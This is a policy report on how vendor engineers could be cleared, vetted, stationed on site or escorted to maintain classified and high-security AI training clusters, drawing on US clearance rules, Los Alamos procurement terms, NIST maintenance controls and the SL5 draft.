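An engineer can't use a clearance on a classified contract until the employer has a facility clearance at the same level or higher. A company can't apply for its own facility clearance, according to the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. The agency awarding the contract, or an already cleared contractor, must sponsor the company and identify a legitimate government need. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage, and the government can process the first engineers' clearances at the same time as the company's.

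Suppose a laboratory with a facility clearance wins a contract to run a classified cluster built from NVIDIA racks. The laboratory can sponsor NVIDIA for a facility clearance, but NVIDIA has to obtain it. NVIDIA also has to submit its engineers' names itself, because contractors may request clearances only for their own employees and consultants. If NVIDIA wants to send technicians from a service contractor, that company needs a facility clearance too.

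Five organisations ran the Korean cluster with 504 GPUs. If a classified American cluster divided the work the same way, each company whose staff had access to classified information would need a facility clearance. The companies couldn't share a clearance by signing a cooperation agreement, because a joint venture is eligible only if it is a separate legal entity.

The rule about consultants offers a limited way around this, because for security purposes it treats a consultant as an employee of the company that hires them. A laboratory could probably use the rule to bring in a retired NVIDIA engineer who now works independently, but the engineer would no longer have the access to NVIDIA's bug database and firmware developers that makes a current employee so useful.

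#### Executives and subsidiaries

The company must be organised under US law, have a record of lawful conduct, and name three officials. The senior management official is accountable for the cleared operation, the facility security officer runs its security programme, and a third official runs its insider threat programme. One person may hold more than one of these posts. The eCFR's *Procedures* normally requires each official to be a US citizen with a clearance as high as the company's.

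The government also considers other "key management personnel", meaning people who own a controlling share or can influence classified work. It can require them to be cleared, or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person's position gives them no power to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. The board would find that hard to affirm about a chief executive who is closely involved in every product.

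A large vendor can deal with this by putting its classified work in a subsidiary. The government assesses parent and subsidiary separately. If the subsidiary does all the classified work, a companion regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, lets the government exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it. But a chip maker's field engineers would then be in the subsidiary, and they couldn't discuss classified details of a fault with the people who designed the chip and wrote its firmware, who would still be in the parent.

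The government can also grant a company a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract. Only a government agency can request it, and the agency must accept the risk in writing. This might suit a small maker of cooling equipment or optical parts that expects to do classified work just once.

#### Foreign influence

The government's review of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) examines whether a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt a classified contract. That power can come from owning shares, from contracts or from a say in choosing directors. Reviewers also consider the company's record of complying with US law and any enforcement action against it for transferring technology without permission, which is relevant to every chip maker subject to export controls.

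A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) is ineligible for a clearance until it puts protective measures in place. For example, it may have to limit the foreign owner's rights or hand control of the cleared business to American proxies. A change of ownership or new debts can reopen the review after the company is cleared.

Foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) looks manageable for NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, which are American companies with widely held shares. It would be much harder for Lenovo, whose parent company is based in Hong Kong. A Lenovo cluster might therefore contain NVIDIA chips that a cleared engineer could service, in racks whose seller couldn't get a clearance. An operator planning for classified work would have to consider this before buying the hardware.

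#### Keeping classified material

A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material. A "possessing" company has this approval, while a "non-possessing" company has cleared employees who see classified material only at other sites. SLAC is non-possessing. Some of its staff have access to Restricted Data at other facilities, but none of the data may be on SLAC's premises.

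Non-possessing status would probably be enough for a vendor whose engineers only replace parts and tune machines at the customer's site. But a vendor that needed to take a classified diagnostic trace back to its own laboratory would need approved storage, an approved computer system and cleared firmware developers to read the trace.

### Access to particular information

Even with a clearance, an engineer is allowed to see only the information they need. The eCFR defines an "authorized person" as someone who has been found eligible for access, has signed a non-disclosure agreement and has a need to know. An engineer sent to fix a network card might need its error counters and firmware version, but not the data the cluster is processing.

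Need-to-know is harder to enforce on a computer than in a filing cabinet. NVIDIA's tuning method requires administrator rights on the server, and an engineer with those rights can usually read whatever is in its memory. The operator can clear the server before the engineer starts work, but some faults appear only while a real job is running. The site may therefore have to treat the engineer as needing to know everything on the machine, which would require a higher level of clearance.

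The most sensitive information requires formal admission, for which a Top Secret clearance only makes an engineer eligible to be considered. Sensitive compartmented information, which comes from intelligence sources, and special access programmes each have an authority that decides whom to admit, so one engineer could be allowed into a cluster while another with the same clearance is not. Nuclear information is divided further. The Code of Federal Regulations' *COMSEC* (2022) notes that some nuclear weapon data falls into "Sigma" categories with their own protection rules, and contractors must record which employees are authorised for critical weapon design information.

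### Engineers who are not US citizens

Only US citizens, including naturalised citizens, can hold a US personnel clearance; permanent residents can't. A non-citizen can get access to classified information only through a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance, according to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*.

To be authorised, the person must have unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, and no cleared or clearable citizen can be readily available. A senior official at the contracting agency must approve. Before applying, the employer needs either an export licence or a written government decision that the information may be disclosed to this person. The government then carries out the higher tier of investigation, although the authorisation can't go above Secret. It covers one programme and ends when the programme does.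 Temporary eligibility is not available.

A leading expert on a new GPU's firmware could conceivably meet the test of unusual skills. The authorisation would still exclude Top Secret information, Restricted Data, intelligence information, communications security information, and anything the government wouldn't release to the person's home country. If the government classified a frontier model's weights, it would probably either classify them above Secret or refuse to release them abroad. Either way, the authorisation wouldn't cover work on servers that held them. Most vendor engineers without US citizenship could therefore realistically provide only escorted or remote-only support.

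### The case of NVIDIA's chief executive

In December 2026 CNN reported that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, received a Q clearance in 2019 through Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The Jerusalem Post's *Huang held clearance allowing him access to US nuclear secrets until 2026* summarises CNN's account. Los Alamos has worked with NVIDIA on supercomputers over the past decade, and the national laboratories use NVIDIA's chips to simulate nuclear weapons tests.

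News organisations have disagreed about whether the clearance was still active. In late November, after Huang had resigned from NVIDIA and returned, CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang still has security clearance, sources say* (2026) reported that he still held it, citing sources. On 3 December, a date given in McKay's *That Security Clearance Jensen Huang Wasn't Sure He Had* (2026), CNN reported that Huang had held the clearance until at least March 2026 but no longer did. One of CNN's sources said that the government had recently revoked it. A day later, CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026) reported that it had ended with his resignation. According to three sources, the government had not restored it 11 days after NVIDIA reinstated him on 23 November.

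The best-supported account is that the clearance ended in November. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department grants Q clearances, said so on the record in an NBC interview. Inquisitr's *Wright says Jensen Huang 'quite unlikely' to get clearance back* (2026) reports that, according to Wright, nobody had asked to reinstate it. A CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Huang Had Top Security Clearance Until November* (2026) also gives November. CNN's account is compatible with this if March was the latest date its sources could confirm. CBS's first report conflicts with it, possibly because its sources did not know about the change.

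The case reveals little about NVIDIA as a company. In *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, Cash (2026) urged Congress to find out whether NVIDIA or a subsidiary holds a facility clearance and, if so, at what level, on whose sponsorship and for what work. Cash, a former counsel to the Senate Intelligence Committee, was writing for The Steady State, an advocacy group that he directs and that is critical of how the Trump administration has treated Huang. His questions are still sound, because the answers are not in any public record.

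If Huang's clearance ended because he left NVIDIA, it was presumably tied to his job there, which suggests that NVIDIA had a classified arrangement with the Department of Energy. Los Alamos might instead have had him cleared as a consultant, but then his resignation from NVIDIA would be a less obvious reason to end the clearance.

Nobody had asked to restore Huang's clearance, which is also informative. If he were the senior management official of a cleared NVIDIA company, he would need one. The rules allow a temporary exclusion, but only while the government is processing the official's eligibility. So either someone else holds that post, perhaps in a subsidiary, or NVIDIA has no facility clearance that depends on him. As Cash points out, you can tell little about what classified information a person may see from the title of chief executive alone.

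A company is not allowed to use its facility clearance for advertising or promotion, so its website probably wouldn't mention one, and NVIDIA's silence doesn't indicate whether it has one. Companies can advertise jobs that require a personnel clearance, so job notices are a better public clue.

Even while Huang's Q clearance was active, he could see nuclear secrets only if he needed to know them. The clearance would not have given him access to an intelligence agency's compartmented information or to another company's model weights. We also can't conclude from it that any of the NVIDIA engineers who work on classified supercomputers are cleared, although some probably are.

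The foreign-contact rule in the case also applies to field engineers. Anyone applying for a clearance must report close or continuing contact with foreign nationals, and adjudicators look harder at contacts from countries such as China. Clearance holders must keep reporting foreign travel and contacts. Many engineers in the chip industry have relatives in Asia or travel regularly to factories in Taiwan. This doesn't disqualify them, but it gives investigators more to check and the engineers more to report for as long as they are cleared.

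### What this means for a private laboratory

A private laboratory that wants to protect its own model weights has no classified contract to offer, and its wish for better security is not a government requirement. Without a classified contract or a government sponsor, neither NVIDIA nor its engineers can be cleared for that laboratory's cluster, even if both sides are willing and ready to pay.

A laboratory may have a classified contract for other work, such as running a model for the Defense Department on a separate system. Vendors can obtain clearances for engineers who work on that system. The contract doesn't cover the laboratory's commercial training cluster. NVIDIA could send the same cleared engineers to both, but their clearances would have no legal effect at the commercial cluster. The laboratory could treat the clearances only as evidence that the government had once investigated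 the engineers and found them trustworthy.

One government programme, the Department of Homeland Security's Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, doesn't fit this pattern. It clears companies and their staff, and the eCFR gives banks and power plants as examples of critical infrastructure. A company still needs a government sponsor. The programme exists mainly to let such companies receive classified information about threats, so it could help a laboratory's security team more easily than someone who repairs GPUs.

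This would change if the government classified the weights or commissioned a classified training run. All the vendors would then need sponsorship, FOCI reviews and personnel clearances at roughly the same time. They could have done little to prepare, because the rules prohibit clearing people for work that doesn't yet exist. This is a serious problem for the SL5 Task Force, which aims to let laboratories reach its highest security level within six months of deciding to. If the plan relied on government clearances, the government would have to specify the classified work well before that decision.

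### Private vetting under the SL5 draft

In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues avoid this dependence by having laboratories vet people themselves. The draft sets five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the model weights. Each person fills in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form, and the laboratory checks it against sources that a private company can legally use.

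| Level | Vetting | Obligations it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form and background checks | Non-disclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Deeper checks | Reports of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the person and referees | Approval by two people for critical operations, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same interviews, with the closest monitoring | Special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the job |

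Rescreening becomes more frequent with each level, from every 18 months at SenL-1 to every 13 months at SenL-5. A laboratory can allow provisional access during vetting if it adds other safeguards.

The scheme has advantages for vendor support. A laboratory can begin vetting engineers now, without a sponsor, and can build as large a pool as the vendor will agree to. The law on government clearances doesn't require the laboratory to reject non-citizens. It can also vet employees of a company that would fail a FOCI review, although a laboratory worried about foreign intelligence services would presumably hesitate to do so.

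However, the draft's highest level is poorly suited to vendor engineers. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the Red Zones unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Even a laboratory's own SenL-4 staff need an escort. To work there unescorted, a resident engineer who replaces optical transceivers would therefore need the same status as someone who controls the weights. The draft could add a separate level for people who need physical access to the hardware but never to the weights. There may be good reason not to, since someone who can open a server can also tamper with it.

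Vendors might also object to the demands on their employees. An NVIDIA engineer would have to give a customer detailed personal information, report foreign contacts to it, and accept restrictions that continue after the job ends. An engineer who served three laboratories might have to do this three times because the draft, unlike government rules, doesn't require one laboratory to accept another's investigation. The laboratories could agree to accept one another's vetting, but each would then depend on whichever laboratory vetted people least thoroughly.

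More fundamentally, private vetting may be unable to detect a spy. A government investigator can consult intelligence and law enforcement records that no company can see. A laboratory would have to check a spy's cover story against much the same public and commercial records that a hostile intelligence service had used to prepare it. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but leave open whether it is enough to counter the threat they describe. If it isn't, they suggest classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information with the government, or new legal authority.

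In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who helped write the RAND report that defined the security levels, proposes a middle course. He wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to work with DCSA on a screening process for AI personnel with access to sensitive systems. This might require changes to employment law, for which he cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules as a precedent. He also wants faster security clearances for key people in the industry, but these would be for sharing classified threat intelligence and wouldn't by themselves admit anyone to a cluster.

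If such a process covered vendors as well as laboratory staff, an engineer could be screened once, with government help, for several private clusters. Someone would still have to decide who pays, who may see the results and whether a rejected engineer can appeal. Nevo's proposal, a short policy essay, doesn't address these questions.

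## Cleared vendor engineers stationed on site

A nuclear weapons laboratory can offer a vendor classified work with a government sponsor, which a private AI laboratory usually can't. The laboratories at Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Livermore, in California, have had cleared vendor engineers in their machine rooms for years. Both laboratories also publish many of the terms on which they buy computers.

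Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) requires subcontractors to have a facility clearance, and their staff to hold personal clearances of the right level, before those staff can enter a "Limited" security area unescorted. Livermore asks about facility clearances well before it buys anything. When it sought information from companies and universities about their supercomputing technology, it asked whether they already had one (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025).

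### The terms at Los Alamos

The most detailed terms are in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5 System* (2024). The laboratory sought bids for a supercomputer that would simulate nuclear weapons starting in 2027, in an area of the site that requires a Q clearance to enter. The vendor would have to get its on-site support staff cleared. Uncleared US citizens could help install the machine, but the vendor would have to arrange and pay for their escorts.

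| Subject | What Los Alamos asked bidders to offer |
|---|---|
| Support hours | One price for cover at all hours, with an engineer on site within four hours of a hardware call, and another for nine hours a day, five days a week |
| Resident analysts | Two for system software and two for application software, all with Q clearances, for four years |
| Spare parts | Enough on site for two weeks of normal repairs |
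| Spare servers | At least 1% of the total, tested and ready |
| Test hardware | A small separate cluster for burn-in and diagnosis |
| Length of support | Four years from acceptance, with an option to extend |

Los Alamos gave most of these terms its highest priority but made none of them compulsory. Bidders could propose alternatives, and the laboratory could decline the option for the four analysts, so the final contract may differ.

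The four-hour response practically requires people who are already cleared and live nearby. At Livermore, even a badge for a newcomer requires three business days' notice. Keeping engineers on call also takes fewer staff than filling a post around the clock. A week has 168 hours, so one such post needs at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting cover for holidays.

If Los Alamos chose the cheaper office-hours cover, the vendor would train the laboratory's own staff to repair hardware at other times. The laboratory has technicians who work day, evening and night shifts in a team that monitors its clusters, according to its job notice *Computing Systems Tec 3/4*. A similar notice for Livermore, Jobg8's *HPC Data Center Operator*, requires a clearance and includes installing, diagnosing and repairing clusters. The vendor's resident engineers are therefore a small specialist group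 within a much larger cleared workforce.

The weapons laboratories don't ask for cleared vendor staff on every machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020) covered clusters of standard parts for the three weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. Livermore told bidders that their repair staff would need only the ordinary uncleared badge. Presumably the laboratories' own technicians would repair whatever the vendor's staff could not reach. Cleared resident engineers seem to be mainly for large, unusual machines that the customer's staff don't yet know well.

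### The people in these jobs

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) makes the Cray supercomputers that both laboratories use, and its job notices give the best picture of a resident engineer's work. HPE's *HPC Technical Consultant, Onsite (LANL) Los Alamos, NM* (2026), posted in May, advertises a job on its hardware team at Los Alamos. The recruit must be a US citizen, work on site five days a week and take on-call duty. HPE also asks for mechanical aptitude and ease with screwdrivers, pliers and wrenches. Applicants need only be able to obtain a Q clearance, so the company is willing to hire a technician before the government grants one.

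At Livermore, HPE divides the work into several jobs:

- The consultant in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *High Performance Computing Technical Support Consultant*, from September 2025, keeps the systems available and manages their software.
- Repairs fall to a separate post, in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *HPC Hardware Engineer*.
- A third person helps with the programs that scientists run, in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *High Performance Computing Application Analyst, DOE Q Clearance, On-Site Livermore, CA*.

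All three need a Q clearance. HPE prefers but does not require one for a system administrator at the same site, according to its *High Performance Computing System Administrator DOE Clearance Preferred, Onsite Livermore, CA*.

Recruiters fill some of these posts for clients they don't name. In 2025, SOC's *HPC Systems Site Lead* advertised a job at Los Alamos open to people with an active Q clearance, a Q clearance held within the past three years, or a Top Secret clearance.

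NVIDIA's notices describe a different kind of job. The notice for *Solutions Architect, Supercomputing*, open until at least April 2026, requires a clearance but doesn't state the level or the site. The architect advises customers and teaches, largely by video call. The *Senior Solution Architect, AI Infrastructure* visits government customers' data centres while clusters are coming into service, and debugs their servers and networks. That job involves about 20% travel, or roughly one day a week. NVIDIA calls a clearance "highly desirable" for it but doesn't require one, and uses the same words for a public-sector networking post.

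NVIDIA's *OEM Solutions Architect* requires knowledge of how to design AI clusters for air-gapped rooms that hold intelligence information. The architect also connects federal customers with NVIDIA's engineers. NVIDIA clearly wants people who can work with classified customers, but these notices are for advisers and visitors, and none is for a technician who works on one machine every day.

### GPU systems on classified networks

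Los Alamos already runs a private company's AI models on a classified GPU cluster. The cluster, Venado, is an HPE Cray supercomputer with 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines a CPU and a GPU. It opened in 2024 for unclassified science and moved to a classified network in 2025. By that August it was running OpenAI's o-series reasoning models, according to *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which published the piece, is the Department of Energy agency that oversees the weapons laboratories. Scientists use Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages.

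The announcement doesn't name the people who service Venado. HPE built it and keeps a hardware team at Los Alamos for its supercomputers, so that team probably does most of the repairs. NVIDIA presumably helps with faults inside its chips, but it is not public whether its engineers enter the machine room.

The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Announces Two New Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2025) names HPE and NVIDIA as the partners for two machines, Mission and Vision. Mission will help scientists assess the nuclear stockpile without test explosions, and Vision will support AI and general science. Both will use NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips. In July 2026, the agency's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) put their full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

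Mission is probably the machine for which Los Alamos requested bids in 2024, since its site, purpose and approximate date match the request. If so, HPE will have to supply Q-cleared support staff for one of the first large Vera Rubin systems. That would be a better test of resident support than Venado, because engineers had a year or more to learn Venado's faults before it moved to the classified network.

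A server failure is also less disruptive when a cluster is running finished models than when it is training them. An operator can send users' requests to another copy of the model, whereas in a large synchronous training job all the other GPUs have to wait. Venado shows that a company's models can run on a vendor's hardware on a classified network, but it is weaker evidence that vendors can support a frontier training run there.

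### What a resident can do on the spot

If a training job hangs overnight, a resident engineer can read the full logs on the machine before anyone decides which lines are safe to send out. If a GPU has stopped responding, the engineer can also copy its internal state before the operator restarts it, since a restart may erase that state. An outside specialist would have to request the data in advance, without yet knowing which data they will need.

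Next, the resident tries to repeat the fault. The Los Alamos terms require the vendor to supply a test cluster that can run diagnostics independently of the main machine. The resident can move the suspect server there, put a tested spare in its place and let the main job continue. If a changed firmware setting makes the fault disappear, the resident can restore the old setting and see whether the fault comes back. Each attempt may take minutes, while sending logs out and waiting for advice could take a day.

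The test cluster also lets engineers check whether a component's failure was temporary without risking the main job. Los Alamos National Laboratory tells the vendor not to put a failed component back into the main system for that check. The vendor should make repairs while the rest of the machine keeps running, within two hours for most repairs and six for a whole cabinet.

Residents also get to know individual machines. Lablup and Meta both found that a few servers caused far more than their share of trouble. A resident who has already replaced two parts in one of those servers will be suspicious when it reports another error, even if each error looks minor. A visiting specialist may know more about the chip but won't know this history unless someone has written it down well.

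All this depends on the resident engineer having unescorted access. Under the SL5 draft, a private laboratory would have to give the engineer its highest level of trust before allowing that.

### When a resident needs help

A clearance can be harder to find than technical experience, and employers sometimes accept less experience to get a cleared candidate. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Technical Consultant (TS/SCI with Full Scope Poly required)*, a 2021 job posting, required a Top Secret clearance, access to compartmented intelligence and a polygraph, but as little as one to three years of Linux administration and about the same experience with large clusters. The consultant would be HPE's contact for "small issues" and would pass other problems on to the rest of the company.

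Some resident engineers are much more experienced. In the same year, SC21's *High Performance Computing System Administrator*, a notice on the supercomputing conference's job board, advertised a post at Los Alamos for someone with at least eight years in the field and a Q clearance. The person hired would still submit bugs to others and track them. At Livermore, the cleared analyst in Jobot's *HPC Technical Systems Support Analyst* applies fixes and workarounds and escalates the remaining problems. None of these jobs includes rewriting a chip's firmware.

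Los Alamos wanted its staff to be able to talk directly to the technical staff of the companies that made the processors, GPUs, network and software, as well as the company that sold the machine. It also wanted a searchable, downloadable database of known problems. Staff at an air-gapped site could carry in a copy, which would give resident engineers some of the information they lose when they can't log in to their employer's systems.

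The vendor may take up to twelve months after a software update's general release to adapt it and make it available to Los Alamos, although it must provide security patches promptly. That delay may be acceptable for a simulation that has run for years on tested software, but a frontier laboratory with new GPUs would struggle to wait that long for a firmware fix.

Sending a broken part to its designer can also be difficult. In its 2020 request, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory said hardware that retains data without power can leave only after a security review. This may include motherboards, network cards and management controllers, since they can hold passwords or details of the system's configuration. Memory modules that lose their data when switched off don't pose this problem. A resident engineer may therefore have a faulty board but be unable to show it to the only person who could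 explain the fault.

Specialists tend to come for a limited period. Los Alamos asked for named experts from the seller and the makers of the processors and GPUs to help move its programs onto the new machine. It suggested the equivalent of at least one full-time person until two years after acceptance, while the resident analysts would stay for four years. NVIDIA's government architect advises a customer throughout the life of a cluster, but the job notice mentions data-centre visits only during bring-up. If a rare fault appears in the third year, the residents will probably have to find those specialists again, and some may have changed jobs or lost their clearances.

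### Applying the model to a frontier cluster

A frontier training cluster differs from these machines in several ways that affect staffing.

| | Weapons laboratory | Frontier laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,560 GPUs in Venado, and at most 20 megawatts for the machine Los Alamos sought in 2024 | Tens of thousands of GPUs, with designs for 100,000 |
| Hardware | One main purchase, supported for four years or more | New generations as they appear |
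| Workload | Mostly simulation programs that staff know well | Training code that changes often |
| Contract | Classified work with a government sponsor | Usually commercial |

Without a contract for classified work, a laboratory would have to rely on private vetting. A weapons laboratory also gives vendors plenty of notice. Under the schedule in the Los Alamos request, the winning bidder would sign in the third quarter of 2025 and deliver the machine in the first quarter of 2027, which left over a year to choose resident engineers and have the government investigate them. NVIDIA says it installs large commercial clusters in three weeks, and a frontier laboratory would be reluctant to leave new GPUs unused while the vendor's engineers waited for clearances.

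Vendor engineers stationed on site can learn the machine thoroughly once it is running. Los Alamos expected programs from its existing supercomputers to run efficiently on the new one, and gave bidders benchmarks based on them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory goes further and writes its own operating system. *Level-2 Milestone 7907* describes an early test system for El Capitan, Livermore's large HPE and AMD supercomputer, that used the same operating system as the laboratory's ordinary clusters. The hardware arrived in February 2022, testing took place in March and April, and staff began moving their programs onto it in May.

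Frontier laboratories also have strong software teams, but they change their code far more often. ByteDance staff often stopped jobs to make such changes. An on-site vendor engineer at such a laboratory would spend more time working out whether a new fault came from the hardware or from a recent code change.

The difference in size is large, but it may affect staffing less than it appears to. At one kilowatt per GPU, including its share of the other equipment, 20 megawatts would power 20,000 GPUs. That is a low estimate of power use for current chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would be at least five times as large. Los Alamos hoped a job on its whole machine would run for more than 24 hours between interruptions, whereas Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs.

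Most of those failures don't need a technician straight away. IBM found that about 2% of its GPU servers crashed in an average month. With eight GPUs to a server, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 servers. About 250 of those would crash each month, or eight a day. A cluster with as many GPUs as Venado would have six or seven such crashes a month. If each repair took two hours, the limit Los Alamos sets for most repairs, a day's eight repairs would take 16 hours. Two technicians working as a pair, with a pair on duty at all times, could just about manage that, which would take a staff of nine or ten.

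This rough estimate leaves out cables, transceivers and cooling, and a new cluster would probably fail more often than IBM's did. It also assumes that every crash needs a repair, which is too pessimistic. Still, it suggests that a frontier laboratory might need tens of cleared technicians for routine repairs, not hundreds. For this kind of work, HPE already recruits people who do not yet have a clearance.

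Specialists are harder to station on site. At Los Alamos, one company sells the whole machine and is responsible for all the hardware and software it supplies, so its resident engineers can turn to a single employer for help. The frontier networks at OpenAI and Microsoft combine equipment from several vendors. Resident support for such a cluster could require cleared experts from each vendor, covering GPU firmware, networking, storage and cooling, even if some had nothing to do for weeks at a time.

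## Uncleared engineers under escort

Clearing a specialist and stationing them on site is expensive when they may have nothing to do for weeks. The operator can instead leave the specialist uncleared, call them in when a fault requires their expertise, and have a cleared person watch them work. US government rules permit this, but they require more than having a cleared person present.

### The rules on maintenance staff

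The basic rule is control MA-5 in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that federal agencies use to protect their systems. An organisation must keep a list of the people or companies it authorises to do maintenance, and check that anyone who works without an escort has the necessary access authorisation. It must also name staff to supervise everyone else, and these staff need both access authorisation and enough technical competence to supervise the work.

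For more sensitive systems, enhancement MA-5(1) adds to the basic rule when maintenance staff lack clearances or aren't US citizens. The current text is on the *Maintenance* page of FedRAMP, the government programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies. Escorts must be fully cleared and "technically qualified". Before work starts, the site must sanitise every component that holds data only while powered, such as GPU memory. It must also remove or physically disconnect all storage that keeps data without power, such as solid-state drives, and secure it. If the site can't sanitise, remove or disconnect a component, it must use other safeguards of its own choosing.

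FedRAMP's Class C baseline, one of its standard sets of requirements, includes the qualified escort but not the storage rule. A cloud provider at that level could apparently let an uncleared technician repair a server that still holds customers' data, as long as the escort is watching.

The other enhancements cover classified systems and people who work near a system without touching it.

| Enhancement | Who it covers | What they need |
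|---|---|---|
| MA-5(2) | Anyone maintaining a classified system | Clearance for the highest level of information on it, and formal approval for every compartment |
| MA-5(3) | Anyone maintaining a classified system | US citizenship |
| MA-5(4) | Foreign nationals with clearances | A system that allied governments own and operate, alone or jointly with the United States, and a written agreement |
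| MA-5(5) | Building staff and cleaners working near the system | Access authorisation, unless they have an escort |

MA-5(1) and MA-5(2) seem to conflict, because the first allows uncleared engineers to work under escort and the second requires a clearance for everyone who maintains a classified system. NIST doesn't explain how to reconcile them, but the likeliest way is the storage rule, since a server that staff have wiped and disconnected no longer holds anything classified. On that reading, an uncleared engineer could replace a part in a server that isn't running but could never diagnose a running one.

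Intelligence agencies have further rules for SCIFs, the rooms in which they handle compartmented intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues these under Intelligence Community Directive 705, which the SL5 draft adapts for its Red Zones. The 2020 version of ODNI's *IC Tech Specs for Const and Mgmt of SCIFs* tells sites to use cleared maintenance staff as far as possible. If a maintenance worker is uncleared, cleared escorts must keep them in sight the whole time. A security officer briefs the escorts and decides case by case how many are needed for a group. Lights or signs warn everyone in the room that an uncleared person is present.

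ODNI is less consistent than NIST about the escort's skills. It requires escorts for people who install or maintain telecommunications equipment to be "technically knowledgeable", but its general rule for uncleared visitors requires only that the escort has a clearance and has attended the briefing.

Rule PE-2(3) of the SL5 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, controls who may enter a Red Zone. It requires a holder of SenL-5, the draft's highest level of trust, to escort a vendor's engineer continuously while the site logs everything the engineer does. It also requires two-person integrity, meaning that two authorised people must be present at all times. It doesn't require the escort to understand the work.

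The draft has no section on maintenance, but it is a partial set of additions to NIST's catalogue and leaves the catalogue's own requirements in place. Thiergart and colleagues intend to build the full standard on existing government baselines for high-security systems, so MA-5 will probably apply eventually. It is unclear which of MA-5's enhancements would also apply.

NIST's recent drafts on large clusters don't settle the matter. Guo and Tomlinson count contractors among the insiders who could steal or sabotage a model, but give no guidance on maintenance workers. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) adapt the catalogue to supercomputers in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*. Several of them work at Los Alamos, Livermore or Sandia, which have to deal with uncleared vendor staff. Even so, their draft lists MA-5 without comment. It also omits MA-5(1), because it starts from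 a baseline for moderately sensitive systems.

### Replacing a server tray

No laboratory has published an account of an escorted visit by an uncleared engineer, so this example applies the SL5 draft and MA-5(1) to a plausible case. A server tray in a GB200 rack keeps failing at a laboratory that follows both, and nobody on site can replace it.

The operator replaces the tray in the training job with a spare server, then asks the vendor for an engineer. The spare makes the visit less urgent. A SCIF's visitor log would have to include the engineer's name, employer, citizenship and reason for visiting. Approval may take days, as it does for a newcomer's badge at Livermore.

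The vendor also needs to know what is wrong, but a reviewer first removes anything from the information it receives that could reveal what the laboratory was training. The engineer may therefore arrive with an error code and a part number but little idea of what the server was doing when it failed.

At the entrance, staff inspect the engineer's tools for unauthorised modifications and scan any disk or memory stick for malicious code, as NIST's control MA-3 requires. The engineer's own laptop and phone stay outside under the SL5 draft's ban on wireless devices. The site can lend a hardwired laptop, but it won't have the engineer's scripts and notes from earlier repairs. On a tray in a Weight Enclave, the vendor's diagnostic program can run only if the laboratory has already tested and signed it.

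Next, the laboratory's staff prepare the tray by removing its drives and cutting the power, which clears the processors' and GPUs' memory. Somebody has to copy any evidence of the fault first and decide whether the engineer may see it.

Some storage can't be removed, such as the motherboard chips that hold firmware and settings. These would need the alternative safeguards in MA-5(1). For example, staff could erase the settings and reload the firmware before the engineer touches the tray.

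MA-5(1) creates a bigger difficulty because it covers storage "within the system". If the system is the whole cluster, the laboratory would have to stop training and wipe every GPU before a visitor could replace one tray. An operator would surely try to define the system as the isolated tray, and would then have to make sure the visitor couldn't reach the other 17 trays through NVLink, the management network or the open front of the rack.

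The escort then takes the engineer through a mantrap, a small lobby with interlocking doors. The engineer swaps the old tray for the new one, which could be the quickest part of the visit if everything works. If the new tray fails to start, the engineer has to leave the Red Zone, phone a colleague, describe the problem from memory, and go back through the mantrap to try the colleague's suggestion.

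The engineer can't watch the live training job either. A tray may fail only when its neighbours are under heavy load, or during one phase of each training step. The laboratory's staff could look for such a pattern in their monitoring data, but they may not recognise it.

NIST's control MA-2 requires staff to check after the repair that any security controls the work may have affected still function. The operator also has to test whether the tray performs properly. The engineer can stay for tests that use artificial data, but has to leave before staff reconnect the drives and return the tray to the real job. If the fault comes back that night, the operator needs another visit from an engineer.

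The old tray stays on site until the responsible official approves its removal and staff have sanitised it. The same rule applies to any tool that may have picked up protected data. The site can also keep or destroy such a tool. The maintenance record lists the date, the work, the parts, the engineer and the escort. If the site destroys the tray, the vendor cannot examine it to find out whether other customers' trays have the same defect.

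### How many escorts a laboratory needs

Escorting takes staff hours equal to the number of visits times the length of each visit times the number of escorts. Nobody has published typical times for escorted repairs, so we assume four hours per visit: one for entry and preparation, two for the repair, and one for tests and leaving. Two hours is the limit Los Alamos sets for most repairs.

Thiergart and colleagues don't say whether an escorted vendor engineer counts as one of the two authorised people who must be present. If the engineer counts, one escort is enough; otherwise, two SenL-5 holders have to accompany each engineer.

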